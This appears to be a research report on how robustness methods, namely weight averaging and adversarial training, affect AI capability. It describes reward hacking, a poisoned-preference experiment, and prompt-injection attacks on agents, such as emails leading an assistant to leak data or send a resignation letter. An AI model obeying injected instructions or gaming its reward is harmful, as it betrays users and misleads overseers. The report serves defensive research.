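The greedy soup nearly matched the ensemble, which has to run every version on every picture. The comparison also shows that the aim had shifted from robustness toward ordinary accuracy. Averaging all 72 versions was the most robust choice in the table, but it lowered ImageNet accuracy. The greedy recipe selects for ordinary accuracy, and it scored 1.06 points higher than the plain average on ImageNet but 0.7 points lower under distribution shift.

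A greedy soup of much larger models reached 90.94% on ImageNet, just above the previous record of 90.88%. The best single version had already scored 90.78%, so averaging added 0.16 points on ImageNet and 0.34 points under distribution shift. The gain is small, but it takes little extra compute for a team that has trained the versions anyway.

Model soups came only partly from robustness research. Wortsman and colleagues wanted to improve both accuracy and robustness, and they describe their method as an extension of averaging weights along a single training run, which other researchers had developed to improve ordinary performance.

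### DiWA returned to distribution shift

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, developed a very similar method, DiWA, with distribution shift as its main target. They explained the benefit by splitting the expected error of an average of $M$ models into four parts:

$$\text{error}\approx\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}+\text{locality}.$$

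Bias comes from mistakes that persist when engineers repeat the training. Variance measures how much predictions differ from run to run, and covariance measures how much the models deviate in the same direction. The locality term grows if the models' parameters are too far apart to average.

Suppose the variance is 1 and $M$ is 20. If the models come from one run and resemble each other closely, with a covariance of 0.8, the middle two terms add up to 0.81. If they come from separate runs and the covariance is only 0.4, the sum is 0.43. DiWA therefore averages separate runs that start from the same pretrained network but use different settings.

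DiWA was tested on DomainBed, a benchmark that combines five image datasets. In one of them, a network might learn from clip art, product pictures and photographs, and then classify artworks. DiWA's best version reached a mean accuracy of 68.0%, against 66.9% for the previous best method, SWAD, which averages weights from a single training run.

That comparison flatters DiWA a little, because its best version also used a better starting point. With the same starting point for every method, the results were:

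| Method | Average accuracy on DomainBed |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 65.6% |
| Average along one run | 67.1% |
| DiWA, 20 runs | 67.6% |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 68.0% |

On a robustness benchmark, the older technique of averaging weights along one training run gave 1.5 of the 2.4 points that DiWA gained with 60 runs.

Ramé and colleagues argued against the common explanation that weight averaging works by finding flat minima. Sharpness-aware minimisation seeks flatness directly, yet it did worse than averaging on unfamiliar image sources. Their own explanation implies that averaging shouldn't help when every run learns the same misleading pattern, because averaging cannot reduce bias. They confirmed this on coloured handwritten digits, where the test data reversed the link between colour and label found in the training data.

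### From image classifiers to reward models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. However, the language model can find answers that score well without being good, a problem called reward hacking.

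As a language model changes during training, its answers look less and less like those the reward model learned from. Partly to address this distribution shift, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues applied weight averaging to reward models in *WARM* (2024). Ramé had already worked on averaging language models trained for different rewards, in *Rewarded soups* (2023). In slides for *WARM*, Ramé described the aim as applying findings from "the generalization literature (& my PhD)" to reward models.

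WARM trains several reward models from one pretrained language model, with different settings and the data in a different order, and averages their parameters. In the WARM paper's experiments, averaging checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from a single run worked less well. Using separate runs, DiWA's main addition to the older technique, therefore improved the results here.

Ramé and colleagues give a simple model of why averaging parameters might beat averaging outputs. Suppose a reward model learns to use some feature of an answer with probability $p$. Averaging the outputs of many reward models gives the feature an influence proportional to $p$. Averaging the parameters of a simplified two-layer network gives it an influence proportional to $p^2$, because both layers must have learned it. A feature that 90% of runs learn then has a weight of 0.81 and a quirk that 20% learn has a weight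 of 0.04, so the ratio between them rises from 4.5 to about 20.

The experiments fit this idea. With a quarter of the training labels swapped, averaged reward models reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble did, and predicted preferences better on new kinds of summaries. In reinforcement learning, a language model trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. This isolates the benefit of averaging fairly well, though only for summarisation. PaLM-L, a larger language model, judged the comparisons and had also labelled the training data, so the result shows that WARM better recovered PaLM-L's preferences rather than people's.

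WARM does not help when all the reward models learn the same mistake. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", its good answers mentioned "AI" and its poor answers did not. A judge then ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%.

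Before reinforcement learning, 19.4% of the model's answers to test prompts mentioned "AI". With an ordinary reward model, the share rose to 100%, and WARM did not prevent this. Two other kinds of reward model designed to resist reward hacking, InfoRM and RRM, limited the share to 59% and 67%. The answers also improved less with them, winning 64% and 70% of comparisons with the original model's answers, against more than 90% with WARM.

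The theory behind WARM would predict this failure. If almost every reward model learns to favour "AI", $p$ is close to 1 and so is $p^2$. With the coloured digits, averaging also kept a pattern that all the runs had learned. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the correlation into their model, and whether it arises in ordinary training is an open question. Still, the result shows that averaging reward models protects against errors peculiar to one run but not against errors in the preference data they share.

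### Averaging the language models themselves

Reinforcement learning can also make a language model forget abilities it learned earlier. Engineers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty from the model's reward. The penalty grows as the model's answers become less like those of its starting version. A strong penalty preserves old abilities but limits how much the model can improve.

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, used averaging to ease this trade-off. During each training run, the penalty measures the distance from a moving average of the model's own parameters, which gradually loosens the restriction. Engineers then merge models from separate runs and mix the merged model with the starting one:

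$$\theta\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{start}}+\eta\,\theta_{\text{merged}}.$$

This is WiSE-FT's formula, and Ramé and colleagues name WiSE-FT as their inspiration. They usually set $\eta$ to 0.3 and start another round from the resulting model.

The merge follows an arc instead of a straight line. Training changed the models in nearly perpendicular directions. If two perpendicular changes each have length 1, their plain average has length $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$, so averaging undoes part of what each model learned. Halfway along the arc, the combined change still has length 1. In the experiments, merging along the arc gave higher rewards than plain averaging but moved the model slightly further from its starting point.

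The best test of merging compares WARP with the same kind of reinforcement learning without merging. Judges compared answers from Google's Gemma 7B with those of three other open models. They scored a slight preference for Gemma as 0.5, a clear one as 1 and a strong one as 1.5, with negative scores for losses.

| Version of Gemma 7B | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
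|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no merging | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, one round | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, three rounds | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, five rounds | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

One round added a modest 0.05 to 0.07 points and took more training. The first round trains two models for 9,000 steps each, and three rounds take 46,000 steps, about five times the length of a single 9,000-step run. A comparison with equal computation would show more clearly how much of the gain comes from merging.

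A model trained with WARP also beat Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's latest release of that model at the time, on six standard tests. It scored 66.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 55.6% for Gemma, and 57.6% on MMLU, compared with 56.4%. These figures are a poor measure of capability spillover because the two models were trained with different procedures.

### What Google used in Gemma 3

Google has documented its use of both methods in Gemma, a major family of open models. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 used "improved versions" of WARM, WARP and a third method, BOND. The rewards included scores from averaged reward models trained on human feedback, and others for working code and correct mathematical answers. Ramé co-wrote the report, so Gemma 3 is connected to research on distribution shift through a shared researcher, not just similar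 formulas.

Gemma 3's use of averaging puts the method at the highest level of adoption, a documented flagship model, but doesn't show what averaging contributed. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored 1338 on Chatbot Arena, compared with 1220 for the Gemma 2 model of the same size. However, Google had also changed the architecture, the training data and the way Gemma learned from larger models. The ablations in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* concentrate on architecture and vision, so they don't isolate the effect of averaging.

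Gemma 3 is a set of lightweight models that Google designed alongside Gemini, its frontier family. Gemma 3's recipe makes it more plausible that Gemini's post-training used weight averaging too, but doesn't prove it.

### The older practice of averaging along one run

Parameter averaging is much older than WiSE-FT. Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky analysed it in 1992 as a way to reduce noise in optimisation. In 2018, stochastic weight averaging (SWA) applied a similar idea to neural networks, averaging checkpoints from one training run to improve performance on new data from the same distribution as the training data.

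Language-model developers now do much the same in pretraining. *Extra-Merge* (2026) takes as its baseline the plain average of the last $n$ checkpoints:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\theta_{t-i\tau},$$

where $t$ is the current step and $\tau$ is the number of steps between checkpoints.

This has a similar effect to lowering the learning rate. Suppose that a model starts at $\theta_0$ and training changes its parameters by $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ in turn, with a checkpoint after each change. The average of the three checkpoints is

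$$\theta_0+u_1+\tfrac23u_2+\tfrac13u_3.$$

Averaging checkpoints from a training run gives later weight updates less influence, much as lowering the learning rate towards the end would. The match is not exact, because smaller steps would also have changed the gradients that followed. *WSM* (2025) uses this connection to replace the usual learning-rate decay with checkpoint merging.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, reported significant gains from merging checkpoints saved before the learning rate started to fall. They also found that the merged model predicts how well the model will perform once the learning rate has been lowered, so developers can judge a run earlier. Lowering the learning rate would have provided some of the gain anyway, so the gain over these checkpoints doesn't measure the improvement over a finished model.

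Two reports differ on how much merging adds at the end of pretraining. The developers of the language model A.X K2 averaged its last six checkpoints, spaced about 1.6 billion tokens apart, with more weight on recent ones. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the merged model was consistently stronger than any single checkpoint, but its description of the merge gives no figure. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes several merges of late checkpoints, after the learning rate had fallen. The model's developers compared the merges with the checkpoint they would otherwise have released and found a trade-off. They did not treat merging as a decisive source of capability.

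### How much each line of research explains

Citations show roughly where developers got these ideas. A.X K2's developers cite SWA for their merge, and *WSM* describes averaging along one run as a form of Polyak averaging. *QAM* (2026) mentions DiWA but groups it with later work on SWA. People who merge checkpoints in pretraining thus know of the research on distribution shift but draw mainly on research on optimisation.

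*WSM* cites Cohere's Command A, alongside work by Ramé, as an example of merging models from separate runs. It also lists Command A, Meta's Llama 3 and a DeepSeek model as evidence that merging is useful in industrial development. This list is only weak evidence of where each company's method came from, and it doesn't show how much merging helped.

| Practice | Documented example | Main ancestry | Evidence on the gain |
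|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging pretraining checkpoints | A.X K2 | Polyak averaging and SWA | No decisive gain for the German-English model |
| Averaging separately trained models | Command A, as cited in *WSM* | Model soups, which build on both lines | 0.65 points on ImageNet for a small CLIP model |
| Averaging reward models | Gemma 3 | DiWA and model soups | 79.4% of comparisons won in summarisation |
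| Merging models after reinforcement learning | Gemma 3 | WiSE-FT and model soups | 0.05 to 0.07 points of preference after one round |

Distribution-shift research therefore explains much of the averaging in Gemma 3's post-training, but little of the averaging in pretraining. Even in post-training it was not the only source, since WARP's moving average comes from the older practice of averaging weights along a training run. Wortsman and colleagues presented WiSE-FT as a return to that practice, with robustness as the new aim. They also found that a moving average of the parameters during fine-tuning could match WiSE-FT's combinations of accuracy and robustness.

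Without research on distribution shift, developers would probably still average checkpoints in pretraining, and someone might well have invented model soups to make use of discarded fine-tuning runs. WARM seems less likely to have appeared when it did, because it started from the problem of reward models scoring answers unlike those in their training data.

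## Where do frontier laboratories use adversarial training today, and what does it do to capability?

Google DeepMind and OpenAI now post-train flagship models on adversarial inputs, mostly text and mostly to resist prompt injection. This is input-space adversarial training, which vision teams left out of large-scale pretraining because it reduced accuracy and required more computation. Both companies report no harm to ordinary capabilities, but neither has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the attacks. Academic researchers have made that comparison on smaller models, where most scores rose or fell by about a point or less.

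### An attack with no size limit

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward private documents to a stranger. The assistant should summarise that message without following its instruction. But it reads the user's request and the email as one stream of text, so it can mistake the stranger's instruction for the user's.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* states the attacker's problem in roughly this form:

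$$\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{u,d}\big[S(M(u,d,a))\big]$$

Here $a$ is the planted text, $u$ the user's request, $d$ the private data the attacker wants, and $M(u,d,a)$ the model's output. The score $S$ is 1 if that output contains a working command that sends the data to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. The attacker can't see the data in advance, so the planted text has to work across many possible requests and pieces of private data. Adversarial training runs this search during training, as PGD training does for images.

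Image researchers keep their alterations small, because a large one could turn a picture of a dog into a picture of something else. An injected instruction can be long and elaborate without changing the right answer, which is whatever the model should have done without the instruction. This difference probably matters a great deal for capability, because developers can train the model to do its ordinary work as before and ignore the injection. Robust CLIP uses a similar training target for images.

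### How Google trained Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind researchers found that an attacker could build a highly successful prompt injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10. They then created training data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps.

First they generated many varied, realistic conversations in which the assistant uses tools such as email and a calendar. Each conversation contained simulated private information worth stealing.

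The researchers then attacked these conversations with automated programs. Two of the programs, TAP and Actor-Critic, write injections in natural language and refine them over many attempts, while a third, Beam Search, assembles odd strings of tokens. The researchers used the results to seed another program, which produced many thousands of successful injections.

Finally, the researchers needed a good answer for each attacked conversation. They ran the model again with a warning about private information added to its prompt, and kept the answers in which the attack failed. A separate classifier helped them discard answers in which the model still tried to follow the injected instruction. They chose this approach partly to avoid a loss of quality, since fine-tuning on the model's own answers should change its other behavior as little as possible.

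They also added reinforcement learning on conversations that contain attacks. This doesn't need prepared answers, since the model produces its own and training reinforces the good ones.

To test the result, the researchers ran new attacks against Gemini 2.5 and compared their success rates with those against Gemini 2.0. The attacks tried to steal a passport number through an email function, which had appeared in the training data, or a calendar function, which had not.

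| Function the attack exploits | Attack | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%, so the reported reduction of about 47% is in percentage points. Gemini 2.5 became very good at ignoring strings of odd tokens, but fluent attacks still often worked, and TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario.

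A weaker test would have been misleading, because a model looks much safer when the attacker can't adapt to it. On 1,799 prompts with injections that the researchers had optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Kurakin and colleagues' image classifier had the same problem with multi-step attacks.

The warning used to create the training answers was also a strong defence by itself. With the warning in the prompt, TAP succeeded in the calendar scenario only 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. In this scenario, one paragraph in the prompt reduced TAP's success far more than adversarial training did. However, the warning may also stop an assistant from sharing private details when the user wants it to, for example with a travel agent.

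Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 differ in many ways besides adversarial training, so comparing them does not isolate its effect, even on security. The researchers suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater capability made it harder to defend against fluent attacks. They had seen earlier that models that follow instructions better can also be easier to hijack. If they are right about Gemini 2.5, the training may have helped more than the table suggests.

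### OpenAI's trained attackers

OpenAI first described this kind of training for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent that clicks and types for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacker could test a draft attack in a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the attack before submitting it. In one demonstration, the user wanted an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's CEO instead.

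OpenAI then trained the agent on attacks it was failing to resist, and released the resulting version to all Atlas users in December 2025. The announcement includes no success rates or capability scores, so it doesn't show what effect the training had.

The company described a more general attacker in July 2026, in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). In the accompanying paper, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain how they trained it by self-play, with the attacker and a group of defending models learning at the same time. A round of training goes as follows:

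1. The program picks a task for the defender, such as finding a figure in company files, and a place where the attacker may write. This is usually one tool response or a few unimportant files.
2. The attacker receives a goal, such as making the defender leak a simulated password. It tests drafts on the defender, studies what happens, and submits its best attempt.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules. Otherwise the defender carries on with its task and encounters the planted text.
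4. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task. Both models then learn from the outcome.

The defender's reward is important for capability because it depends on completing the user's task. A model that refused every task involving outside material would be very hard to hijack, but it would earn no reward. Wallace and colleagues made most of their training environments by converting tasks that OpenAI already used to improve capabilities. The model therefore trains on ordinary work and resistance to attack together, unlike an image classifier trained only on adversarial pictures.

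Early versions of the attacker trained against one defender and tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several different defenders pushed it to target each one's weaknesses. In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders trained against self-play attackers became more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained against fixed ones. This is evidence that self-play, the resource-intensive part of the method, improves at least security.

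GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent production models. It found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, where human attackers had succeeded in 13%.

### How robust the OpenAI models became

OpenAI mixed GPT-Red's attacks into the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. It had already used weaker precursors on earlier models, starting with GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI and GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues. Either way, adversarial training had become a regular part of producing flagship models by the first half of 2026.

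The largest model of that generation, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are attacks in the user's own message that try to override the developer's instructions. However, GPT-Red had also helped train the model.

In harder tests, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half of a set of attacks and tested it on the more successful half. They also kept some datasets, and all tasks in which an agent writes software, out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in these tests, and 89% in the best case. It also resisted every human-written attack from the public competition, after the researchers corrected one grading error. The results suggest that the training generalises well, though not nearly as well as the 0.05% figure implies.

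The same approach continued with the next generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections, which arrive in third-party material, rose from 96.23% to 99.79% of attempts, and that resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%. By then, OpenAI had dropped two older injection tests because recent models had saturated them.

Anthropic appears to use similar training. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of adversarial training through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for resisting malicious inputs. A competitor's citation is weaker evidence than a description of the training itself, and it doesn't show how the training affects capability.

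Adversarial post-training has an unusually direct connection to robustness research. Both the Gemini and the GPT-Red researchers trace their method to early work on images, including PGD training by Mądry and colleagues. Christopher Choquette-Choo and Milad Nasr worked on both projects, first at Google DeepMind and then at OpenAI. Adversarial post-training therefore counts as robustness-derived, and it has reached the highest level of adoption, which is documented use in a flagship model.

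### What the companies disclose about capability

Google's public evidence on capability is a leaderboard score. The adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) at launch, level with other top models. This rules out a severe loss of capability but not a small one, because the leaderboard has no entry for the same model without adversarial training. If the training had lowered the score by 10 points, the trained version would win about 48.6% of its comparisons with the untrained one on a standard Elo scale, and nobody could detect that from the published ranking.

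A passing remark by the researchers is more informative. They describe their work as a counterexample to the belief that adversarial training always makes models worse, and write that this "is what led our data to be included in Gemini's training mixture". Google presumably compared versions with and without the data before deciding to include it. The Gemini team had little reason to accept data that visibly damaged its main product, so the decision is decent evidence against a large loss of capability. It is weaker evidence against a small loss, because the team might have accepted a slight decline for better security or failed to notice it.

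OpenAI makes a stronger claim, that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected". It also tested whether the model refused more legitimate requests, since a model can look secure by doing less. The text of the announcement includes no scores for these tests, and Wallace and colleagues report none in the paper. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and was also more helpful with legitimate ones. But Astra differs from those models in its pretraining data and much else, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effects of adversarial training.

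Even if the claims are accurate, they don't account for the computation GPT-Red used, which was about as much as the reinforcement learning of a production model. OpenAI might have made GPT-5.6 more capable by using that computation for ordinary training. "Unaffected" most naturally means that adding the attacks did no harm, which doesn't rule out this possibility.

AdvProp requires extra compute that grows with the length of training. Training an attacker also takes a lot of compute, but developers can reuse its attacks across models and need them only for a limited part of post-training. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to evaluate models, which it would want to do even without adversarial training.

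### The same model with and without the defence

Academic researchers have come closest to making the missing comparison. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained two open models and tested each before and after. Their method improved on Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains on simple, fixed attacks with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

For every attacked input $x_{\text{inj}}$, the training data contains a secure answer $y_w$, which does the user's task, and an insecure answer $y_l$, which obeys the attacker. Both methods minimise $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a constant and

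$$m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}-\log\frac{\pi_0(y_w\mid x_{\text{ref}})}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The first term measures how much more likely the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, is to give the secure answer than the insecure one. The second measures this for the original undefended model, $\pi_0$, and limits how far training moves $\pi_\theta$ from it. In DPO, the reference input $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the attacked input, so training keeps $\pi_\theta$ close to behavior that the attack has already compromised. SecPO instead uses the clean input, on which the original model behaves well.

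For example, let $\beta=0.1$, and suppose the original model's preference for the secure answer is $-15$ under attack and $+15$ on the clean input. The strength of the training signal is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$.

| Model's preference under attack | DPO signal | SecPO signal |
|---|---|---|
| −15, at the start | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| +15, the same as on the clean input | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With DPO, the training signal has almost vanished by the time the model behaves as well under attack as it originally did without one. SecPO's signal starts stronger on such examples and lasts longer. SecPO uses the original model's ordinary behaviour as its standard, so nothing in the method inherently pushes the model to get worse at its usual work.

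Chen and colleagues also trained on much stronger attacks. For each example, one language model proposed eight injections, another judged how well they worked, and the process repeated 30 times, for 240 attempts. This took 18 hours on 16 GPUs for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They then reused the attacks to train Alibaba's larger Qwen3.6-27B, which took 7 hours on 8 GPUs.

In one test of agents that use tools, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded in 81.3% of cases against the undefended Qwen model, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO. The table shows how SecPO affected Qwen's and Llama's performance when there was no attack.

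| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | Qwen3.6-27B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 46.5% → 46.3% | 84.8% → 84.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 23.7% → 24.2% | 81.3% → 80.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.9% → 81.3% | 97.3% → 96.4% |
| Minerva Math (harder mathematics) | 49.2% → 50.1% | 96.1% → 95.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (following requests) | 23.7% → 23.7% | 80.6% → 82.9% |
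| SEP (following requests about a text) | 55.4% → 59.4% | 93.0% → 94.3% |
| AgentDojo (using tools) | Not reported | 89.7% → 90.7% |
| AgentDyn (using tools) | Not reported | 71.7% → 71.7% |

Over the first six tests, Llama's average score rose from 46.9% to 47.5% and Qwen's from 88.9% to 89.1%. All of the improvement came from the two tests of following requests, so these averages do not show a gain in general capability. On the four tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, the average fell by 0.1 points for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen.

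Each half-point change on GPQA Diamond is a difference of one question out of 198. The drop in school mathematics is larger and appears in both models, so it is worth rechecking, but one training run per model can't show whether it is real. The gains on SEP make some sense, because on that test the model has to carry out an instruction on a separate piece of text, and the defence trains it to keep the two separate.

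AgentDyn is especially relevant because its tasks require the agent to change its plan based on what it reads. A model that had learned to distrust all outside material should do badly on them, but the defended Qwen model did exactly as well as before. The benchmark has only 60 tasks without an attack, so a small loss of capability could easily go undetected.

On another benchmark, Chen and colleagues also measured the share of tasks Qwen completed while under attack, which rose from 65.8% to 74.5%. Users would notice that improvement, but it is better to count it as robustness than as general capability, because it comes from attackers diverting the model less often.

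These experiments only partly resemble frontier training. Chen and colleagues switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning and trained a small set of added parameters in one pass through about 19,000 examples. A flagship model goes through far longer reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, which gives its capabilities more opportunity to degrade or recover. The method also assumes that software marks which parts of the input the model should trust.

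### Cheaper attacks and attacks inside the network

*LOCALALIGN* (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2026) changes what the attacker asks for instead of searching for better ways to ask. Earlier training data often contained injected requests unrelated to the user's task. If the task is to answer "true" or "false" and the attack tries to make the model print a number, the model can learn to reject answers of the wrong kind without learning whose instructions to follow.

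LocalAlign uses a language model to write injected requests whose answers are close to the right one but still wrong, such as "false" when the correct answer is "true". It then gives more weight in training to the closest cases. Each example takes one call to a language model. The researchers estimate that optimising each injection token by token would increase the computation needed for training more than ten-thousandfold. Chen and colleagues' experiments show that searching with a language model is another, more practical way to produce stronger injections.

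On questions about scientific papers, attacks that adapt to the defence succeeded 9% of the time with LocalAlign, compared with 56% with Meta-SecAlign. Gong and colleagues tested models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They report that usefulness on five benchmarks remained comparable to that of the undefended model, and that the largest drop relative to Meta-SecAlign was less than 2%. These usefulness results agree with those for SecPO, but they are also consistent with a small loss.

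Other researchers alter a model's internal signals instead of its text. In latent adversarial training, the program splits the network into an early part $f$ and a later part $g$, and searches for a harmful change $\delta$ to the signals that pass between them:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

This method extends the embedding attacks of FreeLB and SMART to deeper layers, but its aim is safety. Developers can use it without an example of the failure they want to prevent. If a model has a hidden tendency that only some unknown phrase would trigger, changing the model's internal activations might trigger it without anyone finding the phrase.

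Training against embedding attacks has had mixed results as a defense against prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* cites work in which such training, with an extra loss term to preserve usefulness, also protected models from attacks made of real text. Chen and colleagues found that perturbing embeddings did not work well against prompt injection. Google and OpenAI describe training Gemini and the GPT models on actual injected content instead. This content is mostly text, though GPT-Red can also place instructions inside generated images.

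The Gemini researchers also cite four earlier studies as evidence that adversarial fine-tuning often causes a small but noticeable loss of usefulness, so we cannot conclude that language models are immune to the trade-off found in image classifiers. Careful choice of the training answers, as in Gemini 2.5 and SecPO, may keep the loss small.

### Attackers can keep trying

A low failure rate per attempt gives limited protection when attempts are cheap. If an attack fails with probability $q$ each time and the attempts are independent, at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability

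$$1-q^n.$$

If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 of them would succeed at least once about 98% of the time at the earlier rate in the GPT-6 Astra system card ($q=0.9623$), and about 19% of the time at Astra's rate of 0.9979. Real attackers do worse than this if they keep repeating one bad idea and better if they learn from each failure. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that revised its drafts after seeing the defender's responses did better than one that made the same number of separate attempts.

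The Gemini results show that adversarial training can still leave attacks within reach of a determined attacker. TAP needed 2,160 queries in each scenario to find its best attack on Gemini 2.5, compared with 2,700 and 4,320 on Gemini 2.0. The training made that attack less likely to work, especially through email, but did not make the search longer.

Developers have some advantages over outside attackers. OpenAI notes that its attacker can read the defending model's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, and can use far more computation to search for attacks. Even so, OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. Google DeepMind's researchers recommend combining adversarial training with protections outside the model.

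Adversarial training has to continue across model generations, which matters for capability. OpenAI plans to build stronger attackers for each new generation. A capability loss too small to notice in one release could add up over several, or the share of post-training devoted to resisting attacks could grow. But later training on ordinary tasks might repair any loss.

### Most likely no change, but the deciding test is missing

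On this evidence, adversarial training against prompt injection probably leaves general capability roughly unchanged. No published result shows a clear gain in knowledge or reasoning. A large loss is unlikely, given the SecPO comparisons and the fact that two leading companies use the method on their main products. A small loss, such as half a point on mathematics, would be consistent with everything the companies have published.

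Detecting a loss that small takes a bigger test than most benchmarks provide. Suppose a model answers 85% of questions correctly. When two versions of it each answer $n$ separate questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.85\times0.15}{n}}.$$

Half a point would equal two standard errors only if $n$ were about 41,000. Testing both versions on the same questions reduces that number, because their results will match on most questions, but a few hundred questions would still be far too few.

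A proper ablation would start with one checkpoint of a frontier model and continue its reinforcement learning in three ways. One copy would train on ordinary tasks. A second would train on the same tasks for the same number of steps, with injections planted in some of them. Comparing these two would show whether the attacks help or harm capability. A third copy would train on ordinary tasks for longer, using the computation that the second run spent on the attacker. Comparing the second and third copies would show how much capability the developer gave up for security.

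The researchers would need to repeat each run, since runs with identical settings can differ by chance. They should also include tasks in which the user wants the model to follow instructions written by someone else, such as a project's installation guide. An overtrained model might mistake the guide for an attack and refuse to install the software, even though its mathematics and science scores had not changed.

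## How large has the capability spillover been?

In January 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in an interview that AI capabilities and AI alignment were "almost the same thing". In the comments under *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety* on the forum LessWrong, two readers argued over whether robustness research speeds up AI.

One commenter thought that much safety work also makes AI systems more useful, and named robustness as a leading example. They argued that safety researchers who avoided all such work would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays in adoption. The other commenter replied that most adversarial robustness research does not improve general capabilities. They thought safety researchers should make it a rule to keep capability gains minimal, because competition and motivated reasoning make it hard to judge each case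 fairly.

Hendrycks and a co-author defended a similar position in a series of posts called Pragmatic AI Safety. They wrote that nearly all adversarial robustness methods for images fail to improve clean accuracy, and that automated attacks on text don't improve general capabilities much. They made an exception for adversarial examples written by people, which seemed to make text models more capable. Their claims also allow for exceptions like AdvProp for images and for small gains from methods like FreeLB and ALUM for text. The open question is how large these effects are in total.

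A rough estimate based on many guesses suggests that robustness research has given today's frontier language models the equivalent of about 6% more training compute. The plausible range runs from a small loss to slightly more than a doubling of effective compute. For image encoders, the middle estimate is a gain of about 4%, with a range from zero to about 56%.

### Three things people mean by spillover

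Part of the argument on LessWrong was about what counts as general capability. One commenter said that unreliability keeps people from using AI in many applications, so any robustness work that succeeds in practice makes products more valuable. The other replied that value is different from general capability, which meant abilities such as prediction, reasoning and planning, measured in vision mainly by ImageNet accuracy.

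Robustness research could speed up AI by raising a model's scores for the same training compute, or by letting a developer reach the same scores with less, as DoReMi seemed to do. Researchers can convert one gain into the other if they know how scores rise with compute.

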